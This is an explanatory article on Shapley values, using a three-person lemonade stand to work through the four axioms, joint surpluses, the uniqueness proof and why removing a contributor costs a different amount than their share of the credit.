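# Shapley values, the additivity axiom, and why removing a contributor does not cost their share of the credit

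## How joint outcomes and contributors are modelled

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint outcome among the people or things that produced it. It comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics and economics that studies what groups can achieve by acting together. The rule assigns each contributor a number, which people usually read as a share of the credit.

A contributor's share of the credit generally doesn't equal the loss that would follow from removing them. Removing someone with 40% of the credit for a result can reduce it by far more or far less than 40%, and some contributors with a substantial share could leave without reducing it at all. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (Ma and Tourani, 2020) showed that dropping a variable with a high Shapley value from a statistical model need not make its predictions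 worse, while dropping one with a low value can.

The rule is named after Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician who set it out in a 1951 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and then in *A value for n-person games* (Shapley, 1953). He wanted to put a number on the prospect of having to play a game, rather than to divide credit, because game theory assumes that players can value every prospect they might face. Without such numbers, he argued, the theory could handle only fairly simple situations, where no game depends on another. Roth (2016), the economist who shared the 2012 Nobel Memorial Prize with Shapley, describes the value in the obituary *Lloyd Shapley* as a summary of "how valuable it is to play the game from each position".

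### Games, coalitions and worth

The model starts with a set of contributors, $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$, whom the literature calls players. A coalition is any group drawn from $N$, including a single person or everyone. The worth of a coalition $S$, written $v(S)$, is the outcome that $S$ would produce without the others. In this branch of the theory, a game is a list of numbers giving the worth of every possible coalition, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$ for the empty one. Three contributors can form seven nonempty coalitions, and ten can form 1,023.

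Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, points out that the list omits the choices behind each number and assumes that outsiders cannot stop a coalition from getting its worth. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, reads $v(S)$ as the amount that $S$ can be sure of winning whatever everyone else does. He adds that a single number per coalition makes sense only if the members measure gains on the same scale and can transfer them freely to one another. Money roughly meets that condition.

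The running example is a lemonade stand with three contributors: You (a character, hence the capital letter), Emma and Liam. Emma has a recipe, Liam finds good sugar and You draw the posters. The stand's daily revenue, in dollars, depends on which of the three turn up.

| Coalition | Worth |
|---|---|
| You | 30 |
| Emma | 20 |
| Liam | 10 |
| You and Emma | 90 |
| You and Liam | 100 |
| Emma and Liam | 30 |
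| All three | 280 |

Only one of these rows can happen on a given day. If all three friends turn up, the till holds 280 dollars, and someone has to estimate the other six figures because they describe days that never happened. In this example, all the figures are given.

### From marginal contributions to shares

The marginal contribution of contributor $i$ to a coalition $S$ that does not include $i$ is the change in worth when $i$ joins, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. Emma adds 20 to an empty stand, 60 if only You are there (90 − 30), 20 if only Liam is there (30 − 10) and 180 if both are there (280 − 100).

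So the amount Emma adds depends on who else is present. When a marginal contribution varies in this way, the contributors interact. Complements, like You and Emma, add more together than apart, and substitutes add less. In an additive game, there are no interactions, so every coalition's worth is the sum of what its members earn alone. If the stand were an additive game, it would take 60 dollars in all, and nobody would dispute how to split it.

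The Shapley value deals with the four different answers by averaging them. Suppose the three friends arrive one at a time, and credit each with the amount by which the takings rise on arrival. Three people can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | You | Emma | Liam |
|---|---|---|---|
| You, Emma, Liam | 30 | 60 | 190 |
| You, Liam, Emma | 30 | 180 | 70 |
| Emma, You, Liam | 70 | 20 | 190 |
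| Emma, Liam, You | 250 | 20 | 10 |
| Liam, You, Emma | 90 | 180 | 10 |
| Liam, Emma, You | 250 | 20 | 10 |
| Average | 120 | 80 | 80 |

Every row adds up to 280 because the three additions together raise the stand's takings from zero to the full amount, so the averages also add up to 280. The last row shows the Shapley values: 120 for You, 80 for Emma and 80 for Liam.

In symbols, let $P_i^R$ stand for the contributors who come before $i$ in the order $R$. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average over all $n!$ orders:

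$$\varphi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \left[ v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R) \right]$$

Many orders put the same people ahead of $i$, so one can group them by coalition and get the version that most textbooks print:

$$\varphi_i(v) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} w_S \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right], \qquad w_S = \frac{|S|!\,(n-1-|S|)!}{n!}$$

The sum runs over every coalition $S$ that does not include $i$, and the weight $w_S$ is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. With three contributors, it is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 when $S$ has one member and 1/3 when $S$ has two. For You, the sum is 30/3 + 70/6 + 90/6 + 250/3, which is 120 again.

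The model uses random orders to give every position in the queue the same weight. It doesn't require the friends to have arrived in a random order. Shapley called the result an unbiased measure of a player's expected marginal worth "to a coalition formed at random".

### What removal would cost

A contributor's removal effect is the amount the full group would lose if that contributor alone dropped out, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$. Emma and Liam earn 30 without You, so the removal effect of You is 250. Without Emma the stand earns 100, a loss of 180, and without Liam it earns 90, a loss of 190.

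| | Shapley value | Share of the 280 | Removal effect | Removal effect as part of the 280 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 120 | 43% | 250 | 89% |
| Emma | 80 | 29% | 180 | 64% |
| Liam | 80 | 29% | 190 | 68% |
| Sum | 280 | 100% | 620 | 221% |

You have a little over 40% of the credit, but removing You would cut the takings by nearly nine tenths. The three removal effects sum to 620 dollars, more than twice what the stand earned, so the friends could not pay themselves those amounts.

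Emma and Liam have the same share of the credit, but losing Emma costs 180 dollars and losing Liam costs 190. Dividing all the removal effects by a common factor would therefore not make them match the credit either. No formula could calculate both losses from only a person's share and the total, since those inputs are the same for Emma and Liam. Calculating the loss requires information from the game that the share does not contain.

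At the lemonade stand, each contributor's removal effect is larger than their share, but a removal effect can also be smaller. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019), which compares the two measures as ways of assessing charitable work, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. If either man had not existed, the other would still have invented it, so each has a removal effect of zero. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

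Serrano works through a larger case of the same kind, a parliament of 100 seats in which 51 votes pass a bill. One party has 35 seats and five others have 13 each. A coalition is worth 1 if it has a majority and 0 otherwise. If the parties join one by one in random order, the large party turns a losing coalition into a winning one only when it comes third or fourth out of six, so its Shapley value is 1/3. The small parties get 2/15 each. If any one party is removed and the threshold stays at 51, the remaining five hold at least 65 seats and can still pass the bill. The removal effect is therefore zero for every party, including the large one, which has a third of the credit.

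### Where people divide outcomes this way

Dividing profits was one of the early applications. In the 1967 paper, Shapley considers a landlord who owns a cornfield and $n - 1$ peasants who own no land. If $l$ peasants work the field, it yields a crop of size $f(l)$, but nothing grows without the landlord's consent. The landlord's share is the average of $f(0), f(1), \dots, f(n-1)$, with one term for each position the landlord can take in the queue, and the peasants split the rest equally. Shapley compares this "fair division" with the wage under pure competition, where every labourer receives what one labourer adds at full production. That wage equals a peasant's removal effect, and it may be higher or lower than the peasant's Shapley share, depending on the shape of the production curve.

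Costs are modelled in the same way, with $v(S)$ as the cost of serving only the members of $S$. *The Work*, a set of summaries by Krell, a mathematician who was at RAND with Shapley, lists aircraft landing fees and the costs of the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public utility, among the applications. *The Shapley Value* (Winter, 2002), a handbook survey, treats cost allocation and voting as the main practical uses, though others have emerged since.

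Shapley values have more recently been used to assess charitable impact, where the removal effect is called counterfactual impact. Sempere imagines an organisation with one post to fill, worth 100 units of good, and several equally qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. With three applicants, the organisation's removal effect is 100 and each applicant's is zero, because another applicant would take the post. The Shapley values are 75 for the organisation and 8.33 for each applicant, including the two who do not get the job.

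The other recent application is explaining the predictions of machine-learning models, where the contributors are the model's input features rather than people. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a method that assigns each feature, such as a patient's age, an importance for a single prediction. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) counts Shapley values among the most popular tools for this purpose. In the game it describes, the features are the players, and the worth of a set of features is the prediction one would expect knowing only their values. Worth is measured from the model's average prediction, so the empty set is worth zero, as the definition of a game requires. In a linear model, a feature's share reduces to $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, its coefficient times the difference between its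 value and its average.

Researchers also apply the Shapley rule to a model's training examples, and they call the effect of removing one example its leave-one-out value. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) illustrates both measures on a small artificial dataset of clustered points. Removing any single point from a cluster of two or more does not change the model's decision boundary, so that point's leave-one-out value is zero. Only the one isolated point has a nonzero value. That point also has the highest Shapley value, but the Shapley values of the other points vary with cluster size, and points in larger clusters each get less.

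### The four axioms

Averaging over orders is a natural idea, though hardly the only one. One could divide the 280 dollars equally, or in proportion to what each friend earns alone. The usual argument for Shapley's rule therefore starts from conditions that any acceptable division should meet, which the literature calls axioms. Four are standard:

- Efficiency: the shares sum to the whole outcome, $v(N)$.
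- Symmetry: two contributors who add the same to every coalition get the same share.
- Null player: a contributor who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if one adds two games together, coalition by coalition, each contributor's share in the combined game is the sum of that contributor's shares in the two.

The names of the axioms vary. For example, *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) uses "completeness" for efficiency and "linearity" for additivity, and many authors call the null player a "dummy". Shapley's 1953 paper has three axioms and later accounts have four, because one of his covers both efficiency and the null player.

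Emma and Liam both get 80 because their average contributions happen to be equal. The symmetry axiom does not apply to them, since Emma adds 60 when she joins You and Liam adds 70.

The removal effect treats symmetric contributors alike, gives a null player zero and adds up across games. It fails only the efficiency condition, as the 620 dollars at the lemonade stand show. Shapley proved that the average over orders is the only rule that meets all four conditions.

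## The additivity axiom and how it fixes the Shapley value

Efficiency and the null player axiom each concern a single game, and so does symmetry. Additivity is the only one of the four conditions that ties the shares in one game to the shares in another. Take two games with the same contributors, $v$ and $w$, and add them coalition by coalition to get the game $v + w$. If $\varphi_i(v)$ is the share that a rule gives to contributor $i$ in the game $v$, the rule is additive when

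$$\varphi_i(v + w) = \varphi_i(v) + \varphi_i(w)$$

for every contributor and every pair of games. Suppose the three friends run their lemonade stand on Saturday and again on Sunday, with a different table of worths on each day. Under the axiom, Emma's share of the weekend's takings has to equal her Saturday share plus her Sunday share.

Shapley called this condition the "law of aggregation" in his 1953 paper. When two independent games are combined, each player's value in the combined game must be the sum of their values in the separate games. Shapley thought any value fit for systems of interdependent games would first have to meet this condition. Endriss (2025), in the lecture slides *Fairness in Coalitional Games*, finds the justifications for the other three axioms convincing but expects some people to disagree with additivity.

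Additivity also implies that adding a game to itself, which doubles every worth, doubles every share. Casajus (2012), in *Shapley*, a lecture for students at Leipzig University, extends this reasoning to every rational multiple, so the friends get the same division whether they count in dollars or cents. Many authors start instead from linearity, a slightly stronger axiom that covers every real multiple. The difference doesn't matter here, because the only rule that satisfies additivity and the other three axioms is linear.

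### Three meanings of "additive"

The literature uses "additivity" for three different properties, and only one of them lets us infer from a contributor's share of the credit how much value would be lost if that contributor were removed.

| Property | What adds up | At the lemonade stand |
|---|---|---|
| The additivity axiom | One contributor's shares, across games | The Shapley value has this property |
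| Efficiency | All the contributors' shares, within one game | 120 + 80 + 80 = 280, so it holds |
| An additive game | The members' solo worths, within every coalition | 30 + 20 + 10 = 60, but the three earn 280, so it fails |

The names are easy to confuse. The appendix to *SHAP-XRT* (2022), a paper that connects Shapley values with statistical tests of independence, lists the four axioms but calls efficiency "Additivity" and the axiom about adding games "Linearity". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods that split a single prediction of a machine-learning model into one number per input feature. "Additive" in its title refers to that split, not to adding two games.

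In an additive game, losing a contributor with 43% of the credit means losing 43% of the outcome. A contributor $i$ who earns $a_i$ alone adds exactly $a_i$ to any coalition, so $i$'s Shapley value, which is the average of these marginal contributions, is $a_i$. The removal effect is one of those marginal contributions, so it is $a_i$ too. Someone who has heard that Shapley values are additive could easily conclude that credit and removal effect match in every game.

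The lemonade stand shows that efficiency and additivity do not make a contributor's share equal the loss from removing them. The Shapley value has both properties in every game, but here it gives You 120 dollars of credit, while removing You reduces earnings by 250 dollars. Efficiency requires only that the shares add up to the 280 dollars all three friends earn together, whereas the loss also depends on what Emma and Liam would earn together without You. The additivity axiom compares games with the same contributors, so it does not involve anyone leaving.

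### One settlement or two

A rule can look sensible on any single day and still break the axiom. For example, two people, A and B, might work together for two days.

| | A alone | B alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 200 | 0 | 400 |
| Day 2 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Both days | 300 | 100 | 600 |

Suppose they divide their joint earnings in proportion to what each would have earned alone. On Day 1, A gets all 400 dollars, because B alone would have earned nothing. On Day 2 they get 100 each, so A ends up with 500 and B with 100. But if they settle once, at the end of Day 2, their solo earnings total 300 and 100, so A gets three quarters of the 600, which is 450, and B gets 150.

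A and B did the same work for the same total money, but settling once instead of daily moved 50 dollars from A to B. The single settlement applies the ratio of 3 to 1 to both days, so B gains 100 dollars on Day 1 and loses 50 on Day 2. A would therefore want to settle daily, and B would want to wait.

The Shapley value gives each person their solo earnings plus half of whatever the two produce beyond those earnings. A gets 300 dollars and B gets 100 on Day 1, and each gets 100 on Day 2, for totals of 400 and 200. Settling once on the pooled figures gives the same totals, because the extra amount is again 200 dollars (600 − 300 − 100), and half of it brings A to 400 and B to 200.

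Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2016), in *The proportional Shapley value and an application*, extended proportional division to any number of contributors. Their rule is efficient, treats equal contributors equally and gives nothing to a null player, but it isn't additive. With two contributors, it reduces to the proportional division that A and B tried. The rule requires every solo worth to be nonzero and of the same sign, which excludes B's zero on Day 1. If B had earned one dollar alone that day, the two settlements would still differ by almost 50 dollars.

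### Joint surpluses

With two people, it is easy to see what they produce by working together. With three or more, one has to separate what a pair produces from what appears only when everyone is present. The joint surplus of a coalition $T$, written $\Delta(T)$, is its worth minus the joint surpluses of all the smaller coalitions inside it:

$$\Delta(T) = v(T) - \sum_{S \subsetneq T} \Delta(S), \qquad \Delta(\emptyset) = 0$$

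The definition is recursive, so the calculation starts with single contributors and proceeds to larger groups. These numbers are called Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi, who introduced them in 1959.

At the lemonade stand, a single person contains no smaller coalition, so the individual surpluses of You, Emma and Liam are their solo worths of 30, 20 and 10 dollars. You and Emma earn 90 together, so their joint surplus is 90 − 30 − 20 = 40. You and Liam earn 100, so theirs is 100 − 30 − 10 = 60. Emma and Liam earn 30 together, the same as they would earn apart, so their surplus is zero. These surpluses add up to 160 dollars, but the three friends earn 280 together, so the joint surplus of the full group is the remaining 120.

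| Coalition | Worth | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|
| You | 30 | 30 |
| Emma | 20 | 20 |
| Liam | 10 | 10 |
| You and Emma | 90 | 40 |
| You and Liam | 100 | 60 |
| Emma and Liam | 30 | 0 |
| All three | 280 | 120 |

Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Union Shapley Value*, also give a formula that avoids the recursion. One adds and subtracts the worths of the coalitions inside $T$, with a sign that depends on their size:

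$$\Delta(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T| - |S|}\, v(S)$$

For all three friends, it gives 280 − 90 − 100 − 30 + 30 + 20 + 10, which is 120 again.

A joint surplus can be negative. Suppose calculus is worth 1 and either Newton or Leibniz could produce it alone, so each has a solo surplus of 1. Their combined work is still worth only 1, so their joint surplus is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A negative joint surplus means that the contributors duplicate one another's work. In an additive game, every joint surplus is zero.

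### Why only one rule meets all four axioms

Joint surpluses make Shapley's uniqueness theorem fairly short to prove. Casajus's version of the proof assumes only that a rule meets the four axioms. It splits the game into simple parts, works out the only way the rule can divide each part, and adds up the divisions.

The parts are games in which one coalition alone produces something. For a coalition $T$, the unanimity game $u_T$ is worth 1 to any coalition that includes every member of $T$, and 0 to any other. A coalition $S$ in the original game collects the joint surplus of each coalition inside it, so

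$$v = \sum_{T \neq \emptyset} \Delta(T)\, u_T$$

The lemonade stand is therefore equivalent to seven smaller stands that run at the same time. One of them earns 40 dollars whenever You and Emma are both there, and nothing otherwise.

Liam never changes the takings at this small stand, so he is a null player and gets none of those 40 dollars. You and Emma are symmetric because neither of you brings in any money without the other, so you get equal amounts. By efficiency, the amounts sum to 40, so you must each get 20. The same argument works for any coalition $T$ and any surplus $\Delta(T)$, including a negative one. In the game $\Delta(T)\,u_T$, each member of $T$ gets $\Delta(T)/|T|$, where $|T|$ is the number of members, and everyone else gets zero.

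Additivity then requires each person's share at the real stand to be the sum of their shares at the seven small ones.

| Source of the money | Surplus | You | Emma | Liam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Emma | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Liam | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| You and Emma | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| You and Liam | 60 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Emma and Liam | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 120 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
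| Sum | 280 | 120 | 80 | 80 |

In general,

$$\varphi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\Delta(T)}{|T|}$$

where the sum runs over all coalitions that contain $i$. Each joint surplus goes in equal parts to the people who jointly produce it.

The argument so far shows that at most one rule can satisfy the axioms. We still have to check that the average over joining orders satisfies them. The average is efficient because the contributions in every order sum to $v(N)$. A null player adds nothing in any order, so its average is zero. Two symmetric contributors have equal averages because what one adds in any order equals what the other adds when they swap places. The average is additive because a marginal contribution in $v + w$ is the sum of the marginal contributions in $v$ and in $w$.

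The average over orders and the formula with joint surpluses must therefore be the same rule. We can also see this directly. When people arrive one at a time, the last member of $T$ to arrive is credited with the surplus of $T$. Each member is last among $T$ in $1/|T|$ of the orders, so on average each receives an equal share.

### What additivity contributes to the proof

In the lemonade stand game, none of the friends is a null player and no two are symmetric, so efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom together require only that the three shares sum to 280. A rule could satisfy all three axioms and still give the whole amount to Liam. Additivity determines the shares by relating them to those in seven simpler games, where the other three axioms allow only one division.

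One can also add the axioms in a different sequence and watch the possibilities shrink. Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, traced how each of Shapley's axioms restricts the set of possible rules, and Kępczyński and Skibski do the same for rules that assign credit to whole groups as well as individuals. For individuals, their results come down to the following. If a rule is linear, each share is a weighted sum of the joint surpluses, but the weights can be anything. With symmetry, the weight on a surplus can depend only on the size of the coalition and on whether $i$ belongs to it. The null player axiom then eliminates every coalition that $i$ does not belong to. What remains is

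$$\varphi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} p_{|T|}\, \Delta(T)$$

with one undetermined number $p$ for each coalition size. Efficiency requires the members of a coalition to receive its whole surplus between them, so $p$ must be 1 for a single person, 1/2 for a pair, 1/3 for a group of three and so on.

Together with the null player axiom, additivity also implies that a contributor's share can depend only on that contributor's own marginal contributions. Casajus proves this in a few lines. Suppose Emma's marginal contribution to each coalition is the same in two different games. If we subtract one game from the other, she is a null player in the resulting game, so her share there is zero. By additivity, her shares in the two original games are therefore equal.

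Proportional division does not have this property. On Day 1, A adds 200 dollars when working alone and 400 when joining B. If B becomes more productive, earning 100 alone and 500 together with A, A still adds 200 and 400. Under the proportional rule, A's share falls from 400 to about 333 because B earns more alone. The Shapley value gives A 300 in both cases.

### How many games the axiom has to cover

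The additivity axiom is usually stated for every pair of games with the same contributors, even if the games are unrelated. This is a strong assumption for dividing the earnings of one lemonade stand, and a weaker one is enough to prove the theorem.

Shapley's own version dealt only with superadditive games, as *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (Dubey, 1975) notes before giving a new and simpler proof. A game is superadditive if two coalitions with no member in common never do worse by joining forces. This restriction complicates the proof slightly because a superadditive game can have negative joint surpluses. For example, in a game with three people, any two of them might form a majority worth 1. Each pair then has a surplus of 1, so the surplus of all three is 1 − 3 = −2. A game in which all three jointly produce −2 and every smaller group produces nothing isn't superadditive, so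 the proof moves the negative part to the other side of the equation. The majority game plus a game in which all three jointly produce 2 equals the sum of the three pair games. All of these games are superadditive, so additivity applies. Each person receives 1 in total from the pair games, and subtracting their 2/3 share of the game worth 2 leaves 1/3.

*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) made a much stronger reduction. It showed that the shares in a game $v$ are fixed by applying the axioms only to games built by adding and subtracting subgames of $v$. As Béal and colleagues explain, a subgame in Neyman's sense is what remains of the game after some contributors become unproductive, meaning that they are still present but no longer affect any coalition's worth.

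The lemonade stand shows why this is enough. In the subgame where Liam is unproductive, any coalition with both You and Emma earns 90, with or without Liam. If we subtract the subgame in which only You are productive and the one in which only Emma is, coalitions with both You and Emma are left with 90 − 30 − 20 = 40, and all others with zero. This is the small stand that yields 40 dollars when both You and Emma turn up. We can build the other parts in the same way, so the uniqueness proof uses only games derived from this one stand.

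Neyman's theorem weakens the complaint that additivity links unrelated games, but the family of games it uses still includes some that nobody could play. For example, no one can run a stand where posters and a recipe earn 40 dollars together but nothing separately, on the same street where they earn 30 and 20 dollars respectively on their own. A critic can accept the four axioms for real situations and still refuse to apply them to games like this.

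### Rules that meet three of the four axioms

None of the four axioms follows from the other three, because for each axiom there is a rule that satisfies the others but differs from the Shapley value. The table applies one such rule for each axiom to the lemonade stand.

| Axiom dropped | Surviving rule | You | Emma | Liam | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shapley value | 120 | 80 | 80 | 280 |
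| Null player | Equal split | 93.33 | 93.33 | 93.33 | 280 |
| Symmetry | One fixed joining order: You, Emma, Liam | 30 | 60 | 190 | 280 |
| Additivity | Nucleolus | 103.33 | 93.33 | 83.33 | 280 |
| Efficiency | Removal effect | 250 | 180 | 190 | 620 |

An equal split would pay a fourth friend who contributed nothing. When the contributors are complements, a fixed joining order rewards whoever joins last, and Liam's share would drop from 190 to 10 if he joined first. To show that symmetry is independent of the other axioms, Casajus uses a rule that divides each joint surplus according to weights chosen in advance, so two people who add the same to every coalition can get different amounts.

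The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest shortfall of any coalition as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. It is efficient and symmetric, and it gives nothing to null players. Those three axioms allow only one division of each of the seven small stands, so the nucleolus agrees with the Shapley value on all seven. If it were additive, the seven divisions would sum to its division of the real stand, and it would give You 120 dollars instead of 103.33. The proportional rule of Béal and colleagues, which also lacks additivity, gives 159 dollars to You, 76 to Emma and 45 to Liam. The two rules differ by more than 50 dollars in what they give You, so giving up additivity leaves a wide choice of divisions.

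Many rules satisfy Shapley's other axioms if efficiency is not required. Neyman, Dubey and Weber (1981), in *Value Theory without Efficiency*, characterised a family of these rules called semivalues. Each semivalue is a weighted average of a contributor's marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on the size of the coalition. The Banzhaf index, for instance, gives every coalition the same weight. At the lemonade stand, it assigns 110 dollars to You and 70 each to Emma and Liam, which leaves 30 of the 280 dollars unassigned.

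The removal effect is also a semivalue. It puts all the weight on the last place in the queue, where a contributor joins everyone else. *Decomposition of solutions and the Shapley value* (Casajus and Huettner, 2018) calls it the "naive solution". In additive games, all semivalues agree because each gives every contributor their solo worth.

Like the Shapley value, the removal effect gives A and B the same totals whether it is calculated for each day and then summed or calculated for both days together. On Day 1, removing A would cost 400 dollars and removing B would cost 200. On Day 2, removing either would cost 100. Over both days, removing A would cost 600 − 100 = 500 dollars and removing B would cost 600 − 300 = 300, which are the sums of the daily figures.

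Credit and loss are thus both additive, but only credit satisfies the efficiency axiom. Dividing the lemonade money by a rule that isn't additive, such as the nucleolus or division in proportion to solo earnings, still gives shares that differ from the losses, because the shares sum to 280 dollars and the losses do not.

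## Why the loss on removal differs from the share of credit

The joint surpluses that determine the Shapley value also determine what a group loses when someone leaves. The lemonade stand is made up of seven small stands, one of which needs both You and Emma. If You stay at home, that small stand closes and the group loses all 40 of its dollars, although You had credit for only 20.

### The size of the gap

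The full group collects every joint surplus, and the group without contributor $i$ collects only the ones that do not involve $i$. The removal effect is the difference between these two totals:

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) = \sum_{T \ni i} \Delta(T)$$

The Shapley value adds up the same surpluses but first divides each one by the number of people who produce it. Subtracting credit from loss therefore leaves

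$$\bigl[v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})\bigr] - \varphi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \Delta(T)\left(1 - \frac{1}{|T|}\right)$$

The amount a contributor earns alone adds nothing to this gap, because 1 − 1/1 is zero. A surplus that two people produce together adds half of its amount, a surplus from three people adds two thirds, and a surplus from ten people adds nine tenths. The calculation for You is as follows.

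| Surplus that ends when You leave | Amount | Credited to You | Credited to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| You | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| You and Emma | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| You and Liam | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| All three | 120 | 40 | 80 |
| Sum | 250 | 120 | 130 |

The last column is the gap, 20 + 30 + 80 = 130, which equals 250 − 120.

The formula also explains how Emma and Liam can have equal credit but unequal removal effects. Working alone, Liam earns 10 dollars less than Emma, but the surplus he produces with You is 20 dollars larger than hers. His credit includes half of that extra 20 dollars, which offsets the 10-dollar difference in what they earn alone. Removing him loses the full 20, so it costs 10 dollars more than removing Emma.

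The three removal effects add up to 620 dollars because they include each surplus once for every person it depends on. The surpluses of 40 and 60 dollars, which each depend on two friends, are included twice, and the 120 dollars that need all three friends are included three times. The sum therefore exceeds the actual total of 280 dollars by 40 + 60 + 2 × 120 = 340 dollars.

*Agents that Matter* (2026), a paper on assigning credit within teams of AI agents, also describes the gap in terms of who else is present. You add 30 dollars to an empty stand, 80 on average to a stand with one person and 250 to a stand with two. Your Shapley value is the mean of these amounts, 120 dollars, while the removal effect is the full 250 you add when both of the others are present.

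The Shapley value is itself an average of losses. Suppose the friends go home one at a time in random order, and each is charged for the resulting drop in takings. Every order of departure is an order of arrival in reverse, so the average charges are again 120, 80 and 80. You leave first in two of the six orders, when the loss is 250. In the other four it is 90, 70, 30 and 30, because at least one of the people who made you so productive has already gone.

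### What the others lose

When you leave, Emma and Liam together lose the 130 dollars in the last column of the table. Without you, they produce no joint surplus, so their Shapley values are what each is worth alone, 20 dollars for Emma and 10 for Liam. Each had 80 before, so Emma's share falls by 60 and Liam's by 70. Those losses and your own share of 120 add up to the removal effect of 250.

Casajus and Huettner use this split to connect the two measures. They divide a removal effect into a direct part, which is the leaver's own share, and an indirect part, which is the change in everybody else's. If $v^{-i}$ is the game that remains after $i$ has left, then

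$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) = \varphi_i(v) + \sum_{j \neq i} \bigl[\varphi_j(v) - \varphi_j(v^{-i})\bigr]$$

The same calculation works for each of the friends.

| Who leaves | Own share | Loss to You | Loss to Emma | Loss to Liam | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 120 | – | 60 | 70 | 250 |
| Emma | 80 | 60 | – | 40 | 180 |
| Liam | 80 | 70 | 40 | – | 190 |

*Second-Order Productivity, Second-Order Payoffs, and the Owen Value* (Casajus and Tido Takeng, 2021) calls the amounts in the middle columns second-order payoffs. Emma loses as much when You leave as You lose when Emma leaves, and the same holds for every other pair. *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities* (2025) traces this property to a 1980 theorem by the economist Roger Myerson.

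Emma and Liam alone earn no more together than apart, but Liam still loses 40 dollars when Emma goes home, because the surplus of 120 needs all three friends and a third of it was his. Besner (2021), in *Disjointly and jointly productive players and the Shapley value*, states the condition under which one contributor can leave without affecting another's Shapley value. The two must be disjointly productive, which means that neither ever changes what the other adds, whichever other people are present. Emma and Liam meet this condition on days when You are away, but not when You are there.

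### Which rules split the loss in this way

The arithmetic in the table depends only on efficiency. The three shares add up to 280 before you leave, and the two remaining shares add up to 30 afterwards, so the difference is 250 under any efficient rule. For example, if the friends always split their takings equally, your share would be 93.33 dollars, and Emma and Liam would each drop from 93.33 to 15 when you left. Your share plus their two losses of 78.33 again comes to 250.

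How much of the loss counts as direct therefore depends on the rule for dividing credit. The total loss is 250 dollars under any rule. The Shapley value assigns 120 of them to You and 130 to the effect on others, while an equal split assigns 93 and 157.

Casajus and Huettner single out the Shapley value with a further condition. One rule, $\psi$, decomposes another rule, $\varphi$, if in every game

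$$\varphi_i(v) = \psi_i(v) + \sum_{j \neq i} \bigl[\psi_j(v) - \psi_j(v^{-i})\bigr]$$

A rule is decomposable if some rule decomposes it. Every efficient rule decomposes the removal effect, and the theorem is that the Shapley value is the only efficient rule that is itself decomposable. Under the Shapley value, one can therefore split each person's credit into a direct and an indirect part, just as one can split the loss from removing them.

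*Resolution of Solutions and the Multilinear Extension of Cooperative Games* (Casajus and Huettner, 2017) describes the rule that does this. It divides each joint surplus by the square of $|T|$, the number of people involved, which gives You 68.33 dollars, Emma 43.33 and Liam 38.33. If You left, Emma would get 20 and Liam 10, so they would lose 23.33 and 28.33. Adding these losses to You's own 68.33 gives 120, You's Shapley value. One can split the new rule in the same way, and so on without end. The removal effect counts a surplus in full, the Shapley value divides it by $|T|$, and each further step divides by $|T|$ again.

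A simple test shows that an equal split is not decomposable. Suppose each person who leaves gives up the share they hold at that moment. If a rule is decomposable, the total given up cannot depend on the order in which people leave. This is because, by the definition above, $i$'s share under $\varphi$ is the sum of everyone's shares under $\psi$ before $i$ leaves minus the sum afterwards. (Game theorists call this sum a potential.) When several people leave in turn, the intermediate sums cancel, so the total is the first sum minus the last.

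Under the Shapley value, if you leave first, you give up 120 dollars and Emma then gives up 20. If Emma leaves first, she gives up 80 dollars and you then give up 60. The total is 140 dollars either way. Under an equal split, the total is 93.33 + 15 = 108.33 dollars if you leave first and 93.33 + 50 = 143.33 dollars if Emma does, so no single total can be broken down into the shares given up in both orders.

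Decomposability alone is a weak requirement. Abe and Nakada (2021), in *Potentials and Solutions of Cooperative Games*, find that many rules, including every semivalue, meet it when efficiency is not required. The theorem needs both conditions, and it is a reason to prefer the Shapley value only if one wants credit to be divisible again in this way. Someone who only wants to know how much worth would be lost if a contributor left can read that from the table of worths without choosing a rule for credit.

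### When contributors can replace one another

At the lemonade stand, every joint surplus is zero or positive, so nobody's removal effect is smaller than their credit. It can be smaller when contributors can replace each other. Suppose A makes a product that sells for 100 dollars and requires one part, which either of two suppliers, $B_1$ and $B_2$, can deliver. Any coalition with A and at least one supplier is worth 100, and every other coalition is worth nothing.

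| | A | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 100 |
| Removal effect | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

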